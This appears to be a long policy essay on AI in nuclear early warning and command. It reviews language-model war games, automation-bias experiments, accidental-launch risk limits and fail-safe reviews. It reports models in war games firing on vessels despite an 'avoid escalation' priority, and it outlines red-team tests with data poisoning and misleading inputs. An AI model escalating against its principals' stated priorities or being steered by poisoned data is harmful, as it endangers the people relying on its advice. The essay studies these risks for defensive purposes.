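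None of this shows that models are more warlike than people would be in the same games. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models', and Payne ran no human games. People have also taken war games to nuclear use. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea of controlled escalation.

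### Experts and models in the same game

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people in a war game about a crisis near Taiwan. In the game, 214 national security experts played in 48 teams as advisers to the US president. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game. It included military strikes but no nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

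With only 48 human teams, the researchers could easily have missed modest differences, so the real agreement may be lower. The newer models were also no closer to the experts than the oldest one, which is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will act more like an experienced official. This doesn't show that their advice was worse, since the designers gave the game no best answer.

Some of the models' failures matter more for advice than these averages. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did, and the simulated players showed almost no real disagreement in their discussions. A president who asked such a model to simulate a debate among advisers would get what looked like several opinions, without the benefit of real disagreement.

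The briefing listed the president's priorities as protecting American troops, then the carrier group, then avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often with this list than without it, perhaps because avoiding escalation came last. Adding "avoid escalation" to a prompt is therefore not a dependable safeguard.

### How readily people follow wrong advice

Games between models don't test how people respond to AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

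*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had been to university. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, against 9.0% for the comparison group.

These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that about 8% of cadets and 18% of the public followed the AI when it was wrong. The cadets were better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the public, but they were still less likely to follow wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for this. Military training may therefore help, though the study cannot show which part of it does.

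Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure is probably much too high. If it were right, distrust of AI would be a bigger problem than excessive trust. The researchers counted people as following the advice only if they switched answers. The analysis covers roughly as many rounds as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already answered correctly when the AI agreed with them. These people had no reason to switch, and the method would count them as rejecting good advice.

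The 8% figure is more likely too low than too high for a president reading a summary. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and in the rounds that counted they could check the aircraft against a guide. A president may see the AI's conclusion first and have nothing to check it against. But presidents have advisers who can object, and they have far more reason to hesitate than a cadet who stands to gain 0.1% of a course grade.

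In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An AI tool might perform correctly for ten years before its first serious mistake, and by then warning officers would have little practice in doubting it.

None of these experiments tested leaders taking advice from a language model in a nuclear crisis. A better experiment would give some teams an AI adviser and others only human staff, then show both the same false warning. The European Leadership Network recommends using experimental war games to study this kind of decision support. Researchers can find suitable players, since CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used people with at least ten years of national security experience in its games on AI and nuclear crises.

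### Better warning or false confidence

The case for AI in early warning is serious. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that AI can recognise patterns faster and analyse more data than a person, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. If AI cut the time needed to assess a launch from five minutes to one, the president would have four more minutes to wait for radar or call the other side. AI might also find a faint missile track that a tired analyst missed, or recognise that an apparent launch is only sunlight on clouds.

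People can make mistakes by rejecting correct information from a computer. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that officers should always distrust the computer would not have prevented this error.

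The extra time from faster analysis helps only if leaders use it to think. A military could just as easily launch sooner, and its rival might then feel pressure to do the same. Detecting a missile track is also a different task from advising a president, so the evidence against language models as strategic advisers is little help in judging a narrow system that classifies infrared images. Engineers can test such a system on thousands of ordinary rocket launches.

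Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, is more worried about how such tools combine. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to analyse drone video. He saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its formal nuclear decision procedures, but expected AI to spread through the intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapons systems around them. An error could then pass from one model to another, as in the example of the alert that two tools counted, and give leaders "false confidence" in what they know.

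Leaders might not know that AI was involved. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other sensors and networks feed or could feed into them. Maven now supports conventional targeting, and Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US commanders used it extensively in the war against Iran. In a crisis with a nuclear power, an assessment from such a system could reach the president through an ordinary intelligence report, although no one had approved the system for nuclear warning.

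Shanahan's article is an expert's argument, not an experiment, so it cannot show how often such errors would happen. But the danger it describes could arise from ordinary mistakes if people were too busy to trace them. The article also explains why AI warning does not automatically help. A more accurate sensor helps a president who knows how accurate it is, but it can do harm if the system around it makes a weak signal look certain.

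### Rules for decision support

Every statement in a briefing should show which sensor or report it came from, whether AI interpreted it, and what evidence disagrees with it. At a minimum, Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. Source labels would also have helped when two tools counted the same alert, because an officer could have seen the same intelligence report listed twice.

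It is harder to show how uncertain the advice is. A language model can be asked the same question several times and in different wordings, and an officer learns more from "three of five runs found an attack" than from "probable attack". But all five runs can agree and still be wrong. A precise percentage may also mislead, because nobody can check it against real attacks. The West Point cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. A false label of this kind could therefore be worse than no label.

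Commanders also need a warning channel without AI. If one AI tool combines the infrared and radar data before anyone looks at either, a single fault can distort both, and neither can be used to check the other. The radar operators should work with conventional software and report directly to a commander by voice before seeing the AI's conclusion. This requires people who can still read the data themselves, and a military will be tempted to cut those jobs after a few years without obvious AI mistakes.

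For any warning that could lead to nuclear use, a second team should write down its own judgement before it sees the AI's. A second language model is a weaker check because it may make the same mistake. If the team's analysis differs from the AI's, the president should hear both. This could take several minutes, which a state probably has when the missile is coming from another continent. When neighbouring states have less than a minute to assess a warning, it is safer for them not to let a nuclear response depend on that assessment.

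Training should include deliberate AI errors, such as false reports of attacks, missed attacks and summaries that omit an important report. It should also include strange but correct warnings, or officers will learn to reject everything the AI reports. By the rule of three, an officer who catches 30 planted errors in a row could still miss up to 10% of similar ones, so a military should look at results across its whole staff and not rely on individual scores alone. It should also keep exercises off the live system. In 1979 a training scenario reached American warning computers by mistake and looked like a massive Soviet attack.

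Asking a language model whether to threaten or use nuclear weapons is the clearest example of a use that is not worth the risk. The model's answer can change with the wording or the deadline, or when the same question is asked again. The benefit is small because military planners prepare nuclear options long before a crisis. States should also keep AI agents from altering or sending warning reports without a person's approval.

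Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games run by language models should not inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use. Until such a case exists, Matlin would use the games to look for failures in AI advisers. This seems right, given how much GPT-5.2's results changed when the rules did. An official who wanted support for a tough policy could get it by choosing the rules.

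These bans would still allow many uses of AI, such as translating intercepted messages, searching old reports or pointing an analyst to a faint track. They have to cover the staff who write briefings as well as the official software. An aide with ten minutes to summarise 40 pages will be tempted to use whatever chatbot is available, and the president will see only the finished summary.

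## Setting a limit on the risk of accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that states should set a limit on the risk of an accidental nuclear launch, for example below 1 in 10,000,000 per year, and let each military decide how to meet it. Without such a limit, a military that labels every source in a briefing, keeps one warning channel free of AI and trains its officers with planted errors may still not know how likely it is to launch nuclear weapons by mistake.

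Regulators call this kind of limit a *performance-based* rule because it sets a result and leaves the method open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or by an automatic device. A promise to keep a human in the loop is a *prescriptive* rule, which requires a particular feature regardless of its effect.

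Saltini and Pan start from the broader goal that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear use. They want the United States and China to agree on this goal and on measurable limits, then bring in other states. Such limits apply equally to systems that run on floppy disks and to those that use the newest models. This helps because states will use AI in different ways, and models change faster than diplomats can update a list of forbidden designs.

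The word "accidental" needs a careful definition, however. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, call a launch accidental if safeguards fail and a weapon goes off without an order from leaders. They call it *inadvertent* if leaders order it because they wrongly believe they are under attack. AI in warning systems mainly raises the risk of inadvertent launch, as in Saltini and Pan's own example of an AI error. But a government could read the limit narrowly and count only technical faults, which would exclude inadvertent launches.

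On that reading, the United States may have met the limit decades ago. The U.S. Air Force's *Design, Evaluation, Troubleshooting, and Maintenance Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994) required the chance of a fault launching each ground-based missile to be below 1 in a trillion over the system's lifetime. For a force of 400 missiles, that adds up to 1 in 2.5 billion. The Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) still contains numerical requirements for inadvertent launch. Neither document limits the chance that a president will give a valid order because of a false warning.

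### How reactor regulators came to use numbers

Saltini and Pan take their method from civil nuclear power. In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace how each could get past the safeguards, and estimate the chance that each safeguard fails. They use *event trees* to work forwards from a starting event through the safeguards, and *fault trees* to work backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

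The first big assessment of this kind for reactors was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which took three years and cost $3 million. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock, officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. The study greatly improved on earlier fault trees but had little data, and its summary presented very low probabilities with more confidence than the calculations justified. An outside committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disavowed the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant and mistakes by its operators, both of which the study had identified as important causes of a meltdown. The study had been more useful for finding ways that a reactor could fail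 than for estimating their probabilities.

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals. For people living near a plant, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of sudden death from other accidents, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. The policy also stated that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in 1,000,000 years of reactor operation, the benchmark Saltini and Pan cite as their precedent.

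This precedent is weaker than it looks. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commissioners only proposed the benchmark for their staff to examine further. The staff spent years trying to define a "large release". They found that at a frequency of one in a million, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and in June 1993 the NRC let them stop. It relied instead on two simpler figures: a core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and if it does, the containment building should fail less than one time in ten. In 1990 the commissioners also said that the results were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They used the goals to judge whether their regulations as a whole were strict enough, not whether a particular plant was safe.

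The NRC's 1995 policy (Federal Register, 1995) called for more use of risk assessment wherever the methods and data were good enough. Risk assessment was meant to complement fixed rules and *defence in depth*, the use of several layers of protection in case one fails. Saltini and Pan also want to keep defence in depth, but they would require states to change any command system whose calculated risk was over the limit. The NRC was unwilling to give calculated risk that much weight for reactors. Reactors are also easier to assess, because pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

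### An event tree with invented numbers

Suppose an AI tool in a warning centre reports ten threats a year that do not exist. An automatic check compares each report with other data and misses 1 false report in 100. Operators examine what the check lets through and also miss 1 in 100. Leaders act on 1 in 1,000 of the false reports that reach them. These figures are invented, and only the method comes from Saltini and Pan. The risk of a mistaken launch is

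10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000 per year,

which is ten times over the limit. The calculation also covers only one starting event. A full assessment would add the risks from failed sensors, hacked networks and anything else that could produce a false warning.

Multiplying the two middle figures is correct only if the checks fail independently. Suppose instead that both checks rely on the same AI output, so the operators miss 3 in 10 of the reports that reach them.

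| Stage | False reports getting past it, with independent checks | With both checks using the same AI output |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 10 a year | 10 a year |
| Automatic check | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10 years |
| Operators | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 33 years |
| Leaders | 1 in 1,000,000 years | 1 in 33,000 years |

The risk rises thirtyfold, to 300 times the limit, although the state has not removed any safeguards. Both versions involve people at two stages, so both would satisfy a promise of human control.

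Testing the operators by themselves might not reveal that they tend to miss the same false reports as the automatic check. If they miss 30% of the false reports that fool the automatic check and 0.7% of all the others, their overall miss rate is still about 1 in 100. The military has to run the same false reports past both checks and count how often both fail.

Making the two checks independent would reduce the risk more than improving the AI tool would. If the developers cut the false reports from ten a year to one but the checks still shared an output, the risk would be about 1 in 330,000 per year. If the tool stayed the same but the operators had a display of separate radar data, making the checks independent again, the risk would be 1 in 1,000,000 per year. A military with money for only one of these improvements should probably buy the radar display.

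### Thirty million years of testing

No test could show directly that a whole command system meets the limit. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate below 1 in 10,000,000 per year with 95% confidence takes about 30 million system-years without a failure. This would take 30 years with a thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time. Any change to the software would restart the count, as it would for a reactor's protection system. The simulators would also include only the kinds of failure their designers had thought of.

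Dividing the problem into stages makes it more practical to test. To show that an automatic check misses fewer than 1 false report in 100, a laboratory needs about 300 reports without a miss, which might take a few days. To show that the check and the operators together miss fewer than 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. The second test is a lot of work for the operators, but a large military could complete it over several years using invented reports, if it could make them realistic enough.

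The leaders' stage has no such test. Showing that leaders act on fewer than 1 in 1,000 false warnings would take about 3,000 cases in which a leader believed that missiles might be coming and held back. War games can provide only limited evidence because the players know that nobody will die.

### The record of false alarms

Past false alarms provide some data on the earlier stages. In June 1980, seven months after the training scenario reached American warning computers, a faulty chip made the screens show a constantly changing number of missiles. In both cases, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. In 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet false alarm. Ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, so Stanislav Petrov had to rely on his own judgement.

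Each alarm had a different cause. An analyst drawing an event tree in 1978 would probably have included a failed sensor, but might well have left out a training exercise appearing on the real screens. The American alarms are also good evidence for independent checks, because the fault in the computers did not affect the sensors.

The United States recorded 999 low-level missile alarms from 1977 to 1983, between 43 and 255 a year, according to the figures that Barrett and colleagues use. Six became serious enough for a *threat assessment conference*, which normally requires a second type of sensor to support the first. None led to the next stage, in which the president is briefed and decides whether to launch. But with only six cases, the true share of serious alarms that would reach the president could be as high as 39%, and there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none.

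One false alarm outside the United States is known to have reached leaders. In January 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin had to consider a response. One such case in the 37 years that Barrett and colleagues examined is closer to the rate in the right-hand column of the event tree, one every 33 years, than to the rate in the other column, one every 1,000 years. The comparison is rough because the tree's figures are invented and the Russian system did not use modern AI.

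A crisis can weaken the checks against accidental launch. In their *Appendix and Supplement*, Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who found that the American warning command in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. If intelligence already pointed to an attack, a false alarm from one faulty sensor could produce that confidence. Even a sensor that stopped reporting might count as evidence, since saboteurs could have disabled it.

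An average over the year can hide a high risk during crises. Barrett and colleagues take one crisis in 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days, as the most likely pattern, which would put the two countries in crisis about 0.1% of the time. In their main model, roughly half of the risk comes from those few days. Because crises are so rare, a command system could be a thousand times as dangerous in a crisis as Saltini and Pan's limit allows and still meet the limit on average, if it was almost perfectly safe the rest of the time. A separate limit for crises would prevent this.

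### Estimates of inadvertent war

Barrett and colleagues combined all this in a fault tree for inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They treated false alarms as random events with a constant average rate, known as a *Poisson process*. For each type of alarm *i*, they multiplied its yearly rate, xᵢ, by the probabilities pᵢⱼ of everything else that has to go wrong, such as the alarm reaching a leader and the leader deciding to launch. The total rate is the sum over all types:

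x = Σᵢ (xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …)

The chance of at least one such launch in t years is then 1 − e^(−xt). Because they did not know the inputs, they gave each one a range of possible values and ran the model 10,000 times with different combinations.

| Assumption about leaders | Mean risk per year | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| They might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
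| They would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The first range spans a factor of 350, and the second spans a factor of 5,000. Even the lowest figure, 0.001%, is 100 times Saltini and Pan's limit. If these estimates are even roughly right, the existing systems would exceed the limit even without new AI.

The estimates depend heavily on guesses. For the chance that a leader would launch after a serious false alarm in a crisis, Barrett and colleagues found no relevant cases, so they allowed any value from 0 to 1. For calmer times they had only one case, the Norwegian rocket, and their formula gives an average of one in three. The event tree uses 1 in 1,000, which also has little evidence behind it. Using one in three instead would raise the risk with independent checks from 1 in 1,000,000 per year to 1 in 3,000 per year.

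History does little to narrow the range. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out only annual risks above about 8%. Even if the true risk were 2% a year, there would be a 47% chance of 37 years without one. The alarm data are also old, because the American warning command stopped publishing its false alarm rates in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are probably too high, but the total could be too low because the model leaves out many ways to fail. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to any single result.

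The model is more useful for comparing options. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, because leaders would have more time to recognise a false alarm. If both took their forces off alert half of the time, without the other side knowing when, the median risk would fall by about half. These comparisons are still uncertain, but less so than the totals, because many of the doubtful inputs are the same before and after the change. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) similarly found the policy relevance of an overall risk figure unclear, but considered risk analysis valuable for comparing options and answering narrower questions.

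States could judge AI in the same way, by comparing a warning system with and without the new tool. In the invented example, relying on one AI output raises the risk thirtyfold whether leaders would act on one false warning in 1,000 or one in three. The comparison would be unreliable if the tool also changed how leaders behave, for example through automation bias, so it would have to include war games with and without the AI briefing. This approach fits Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not add to the risk, better than their absolute limit does. Its main weakness is that it treats today's risk, which may be far too high, as acceptable.

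### Objections to a limit

A risk assessment can add up only the failures that someone has thought of. NTI's *A Perfect Record* lists this among the difficulties of assessing an event that has never happened, along with scarce data, subjective judgements and the complicated role of people. AI makes the problem worse because a large model can fail in ways that its developers did not expect. Listing the known failures is still useful. Hellman points out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the method can uncover paths to nuclear use that might otherwise be missed, as the 1975 study did for reactors. Assessors should present the total as a minimum. If the known failures alone exceed the limit, the system fails the test, but a total below the limit does not prove that the system is safe.

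Secrecy is a bigger problem for an agreement between rivals. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of how the American military tests its nuclear command system, notes that the performance figures are classified and that outsiders cannot tell how the military would assess an AI algorithm's reliability. Neither China nor the United States could check the other's claim of 1 in 10,000,000, and a state could appear to meet the limit by putting a lower figure into one branch of the tree. Saltini and Pan say that rigid rules would be very hard to verify for something as intangible as AI, but their own limit would be at least as hard to verify, since an inspector can check some rigid rules by sight, such as whether a launch control centre has two switches.

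The number could also give false assurance, as the summary of the 1975 reactor study did. A general who wants to install an AI tool could cite "1 in 10,000,000" in its favor, and few politicians would ask where the figure came from. Pressure from rivals could then lead a state to loosen the limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that arms-race thinking has already lowered safety thresholds for AI, whose governance never adopted goals like those for nuclear power. But vague rules are easy to bend too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that most thresholds for AI risk are still qualitative, and a company can argue for years about whether a model gives "meaningful uplift". If a state quietly changed a numerical limit from 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 100,000, there would at least be a record of the change.

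A limit on mistaken launches also covers only half of the "always/never" requirement. A state could meet it by making its weapons very slow to fire, but its generals would object that the weapons might not fire after a real attack. A government would therefore want a second limit, on the chance that its weapons fail to fire when the president orders a launch. The two goals conflict less for a state whose submarines can survive a first strike, because its leaders can wait and still retaliate.

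Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They argue that the effort would still be worthwhile because it would show that promising human control is not enough. This is a good answer to the objection that the inputs are unknown, because a government that cannot estimate how often its officers would catch a false AI warning has no basis for saying that they make the system safe.

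The reply assumes that the analysts would admit failure and that someone would listen. Officials who have already paid for an AI tool have reason to prefer a doubtful risk estimate to none, as did those who wanted to prove reactors safe in the 1970s. Outsiders could read and criticize the reactor study, but an assessment of nuclear command would be secret, so it would need critics who had security clearances and did not work for the people buying the system.

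There may be little existing work to build on. RAND observed in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. In their second, partly restricted study, the National Academies found many government analyses of particular nuclear risks but few of the overall risk.

### A framework for the Pentagon

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* is a more modest proposal. It sets no numerical limit, but asks the US government to test AI in a standard way before using it in nuclear command or in looking after the stockpile. The tests would cover three problems:

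- **False output.** Testers would measure how often a model makes things up, using data like those it would meet in service, some of which would be highly sensitive.
- **People working with the AI.** Operators would use the system when tired, distracted or under pressure, so that testers could see whether they rely on it too much.
- **Security.** Red teams would attack the system and its operators, for example with corrupted training data or inputs designed to mislead the model.

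The Pentagon's nuclear and policy offices, Strategic Command (which runs the nuclear forces), the research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration would write the framework. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it with Strategic Command. The proposal would also add that office and DARPA to the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior defence and energy officials coordinate decisions on the arsenal, because the council has few members who focus on AI.

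These tests could supply some of the figures that an event tree needs. The first would help estimate how many false reports the AI produces, and the second how often operators miss them. The proposal does not mention testing the operators and the automatic check on the same false reports. The framework should add this test, because without it a thirtyfold error could go unnoticed.

The proposal is also unclear about what happens when a tool does badly. Without a pass mark, Strategic Command could complete every test, record the results and install the tool anyway. Strategic Command would also help judge systems it wants to use. A simple improvement would be to set the pass mark before testing starts, based on how well the current system does without the tool, and to let someone outside Strategic Command refuse approval.

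## Fail-safe reviews and technical barriers in weapons systems

Reducing the risk of a mistaken launch, rather than just estimating it, requires barriers such as a lock on the weapon or a rule that two people must act together. Nuclear-armed states introduced such barriers long before AI. The Pentagon uses the term *nuclear surety* for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control while making sure they still work.

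Defense Department Directive 3150.02 sets four surety standards. Each one calls for "positive measures", meaning features or procedures that exist mainly to meet it. In plain words, the standards are:

- A weapon in an accident must not produce a nuclear explosion.
- Nobody can deliberately arm or launch a weapon without a valid order.
- A weapon must not arm or launch by mistake, in normal conditions or in plausible abnormal ones such as a fire.
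- Thieves and attackers must not be able to get at the weapon.

Some of the best-known barriers serve the second standard. A *permissive action link* is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or carry out a critical step alone, and each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

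### What the old barriers take for granted

| Barrier | What it prevents | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | Use by someone without the code | The lock works, and the code arrives only with a valid order |
| Two-person rule | A wrong act by one person | The second person can recognise a wrong act |
| Protection against accidents | A nuclear explosion in a fire or crash | Parts respond to heat and shock as they did in tests |
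| Certified launch software | A launch caused by a software fault | The program behaves in service as it did in tests |

The last two barriers depend most directly on components behaving as designed. Even when the components do, the barriers may fail in a situation the designers overlooked. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. On one of the bombs, several safety devices operated as they would have after a deliberate release. An engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory later concluded that a single switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

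A learned AI component makes oversights more likely, because nobody specified how it should respond in each case. The coded lock and the two-person rule are less vulnerable, since an AI tool elsewhere in the system cannot supply a code it does not have. But two officers who read the same AI summary may agree to take the wrong action.

If a president orders a strike because of a false AI warning, all four standards are still met, because none of these barriers checks whether the warning behind an order is accurate.

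A well-designed barrier can also fail to provide protection in practice. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the code for American Minuteman missiles was for years a row of eight zeros. The Air Force denied it. Design documents cannot settle such a dispute, so reviewers have to check what crews actually do.

### How a fail-safe review works

A fail-safe review examines the barriers together, along with the procedures around them. In the early 1990s, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, to chair an independent committee to carry out such a review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that has campaigned for new reviews since 2020, describes the committee's work in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). Three working groups covered security,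 technology and risk reduction, and five study groups covered narrower subjects. To protect its independence, the committee heard from experts outside government, used red teams and took account of dissenting views.

The committee had to examine both halves of "always/never", which it called "assure/assure-against". It looked for vulnerabilities in the command system and considered how a war might start through an accident, a misreading or terrorism. It also studied two possible barriers: coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea and devices that could destroy a weapon after launch. The study group on destruct devices came up with five options, including a "bi-national" one that presumably would have given Moscow a role.

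Steven Andreasen, who later worked on arms control at the White House, writes in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024) that the committee produced more than 50 steps. Only one is clearly documented in public sources. The Navy added coded control devices to its ballistic missile submarines, finishing in 1996 or 1997. The Pentagon also clarified some procedures for emergency action messages, the coded orders sent to the crews. It is unclear what happened to the idea of destruct devices, because much of the report is still classified.

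A committee can only recommend, so its influence depends on whether officials act on its findings. In 2014 the Department of Defense announced the results of an internal and an external review of its nuclear forces, and the actions it was taking in response. One finding was that three missile bases shared a single set of tools for attaching warheads and sent it between them by FedEx. This was embarrassing enough to get fixed quickly, but officials would find it much easier to put off fixing a subtle fault in how two AI tools exchange data.

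The DoD Inspector General found a related weakness in how the Pentagon runs its nuclear forces. Some of the required oversight bodies did not exist, and officials rarely documented how they made decisions, including decisions about risk. If nobody records why the Pentagon accepted a risk, the next reviewers cannot tell whether the reason still holds. Each finding should therefore have a deadline and a named official, who should explain in writing any decision to reject it.

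The commanders who run American nuclear forces also assess their own systems every two years, under a law in *Chapter 24* of the U.S. Code. They know the systems better than outsiders do but have budgets and careers to protect, so an independent review is useful mainly for questions they would rather not ask.

### The review that Congress ordered

In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered a new independent review, conducted "in a manner similar to" the one in 1992. The Biden administration said the review would cover nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that detect and assess an attack. It ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*.

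There is no public list of the review's recommendations, and outsiders do not know how much the reviewers looked at AI or whether the Pentagon has changed anything as a result. In *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet from before the review, NTI asked Congress to track the results and support the most important ones. Congress may be doing so privately.

Any findings the reviewers made about AI are now at least two years old. The models that took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network did not exist in 2024. Andreasen wanted the next president to make such reviews a regular practice, which looks more urgent when the technology changes this much between reviews.

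A state can review its own systems without a treaty and without disclosing anything to a rival. NTI has held workshops to encourage such reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Those countries do not include Russia, which has as much reason as any state to look for faults in its own system. A Russian review would also benefit Russia's rivals, since a Russian false alarm could kill Americans.

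### Why AI changes the review

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that take AI into account. It argued that earlier reviews may have rested on three assumptions that no longer hold: systems behave largely as designed, human judgement is central to decisions, and engineers can adequately test a technology before using it. AI also affects many systems at once, whereas a new radio or radar is a distinct piece of equipment. The companies that build the best models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

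The doubt about testing is well founded. Regulators of civil nuclear plants reached much the same conclusion about AI in reactors, which are easier to assess. It is harder to tell whether human judgement is still central, because governments do not disclose how much officers and leaders rely on AI. A review with access to those people and their records could find out.

The organisation has promoted fail-safe reviews for years, so it has an interest in this conclusion and might have recommended them whatever the new technology was. Still, some kind of review has to come first, because nobody can decide which barriers an AI tool needs without knowing where the tool is and what it affects.

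### What an AI review would do, step by step

Suppose an intelligence agency buys an AI tool to count mobile missile launchers in satellite images for conventional war planning. Nobody considers the tool part of NC3, but after a year, analysts in the missile-warning centre start using its daily count to judge how ready a rival is to attack.

A fail-safe review should list every AI component. A review that starts from the official list of nuclear systems would miss the launcher tool. Shanahan noted in 2025 that even the fullest descriptions of the American system leave out much of what is connected to it. It would be better to start from the president's briefing and trace its information back through each stage. Reviewers would also have to ask suppliers whether their ordinary software now contains an AI model, and ask aides whether they use chatbots, without threatening to punish them.

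A fail-safe review could have to cover many components. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was now "integral" to its mission. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that the most serious dangers may come less from AI with direct authority over weapons than from AI that changes what commanders believe, affects how fast they decide, or takes actions for them. If he is right, most of the components that matter are outside the nuclear system.

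Reviewers need to trace the connections between a command system's components, including those missing from its diagrams. A system with 250 components has 31,125 possible pairs (250 × 249 / 2), although most are not connected. Network scans would reveal cables and data links, but not an analyst who reads the launcher count on one screen and types it into a report on another. To catch this, reviewers could put a harmless, clearly labelled test report into a copy of the system, with the usual staff at work, and see where its contents turn up. Using a copy avoids a repeat of the 1979 false alarm, when a training scenario appeared on live warning displays as a real attack.

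Tracing would also show where conventional and nuclear systems share equipment. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns that such sharing could make a cyberattack on conventional forces look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal (Kimball, 2026, in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Misconfigured software for conventional operations could also affect nuclear ones.

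**Reviewers should test the launcher tool under attack and with bad data.** An ordinary test would show the tool clear images and compare its counts with the right ones. Reviewers should also give it images of decoys, clouded images and week-old images with today's date. A red team should try to break into the tool's computers and corrupt the data it learns from (*data poisoning*). Reviewers should then test the tool and its users together. For example, they could have the tool report that 40 launchers have left their base when the true number is four, and record whether anyone in the warning centre notices and how long it takes.

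Red teams are useful only if somebody has to listen to them. If a team finds a serious fault and the office that owns the tool disagrees, the team should be able to take the dispute directly to the defence secretary.

**Each update should need new approval.** Military software that can affect a launch normally needs a new safety check when it changes. The launcher tool would not get this check because it has no official nuclear role, so the review would first have to extend the rule to cover it.

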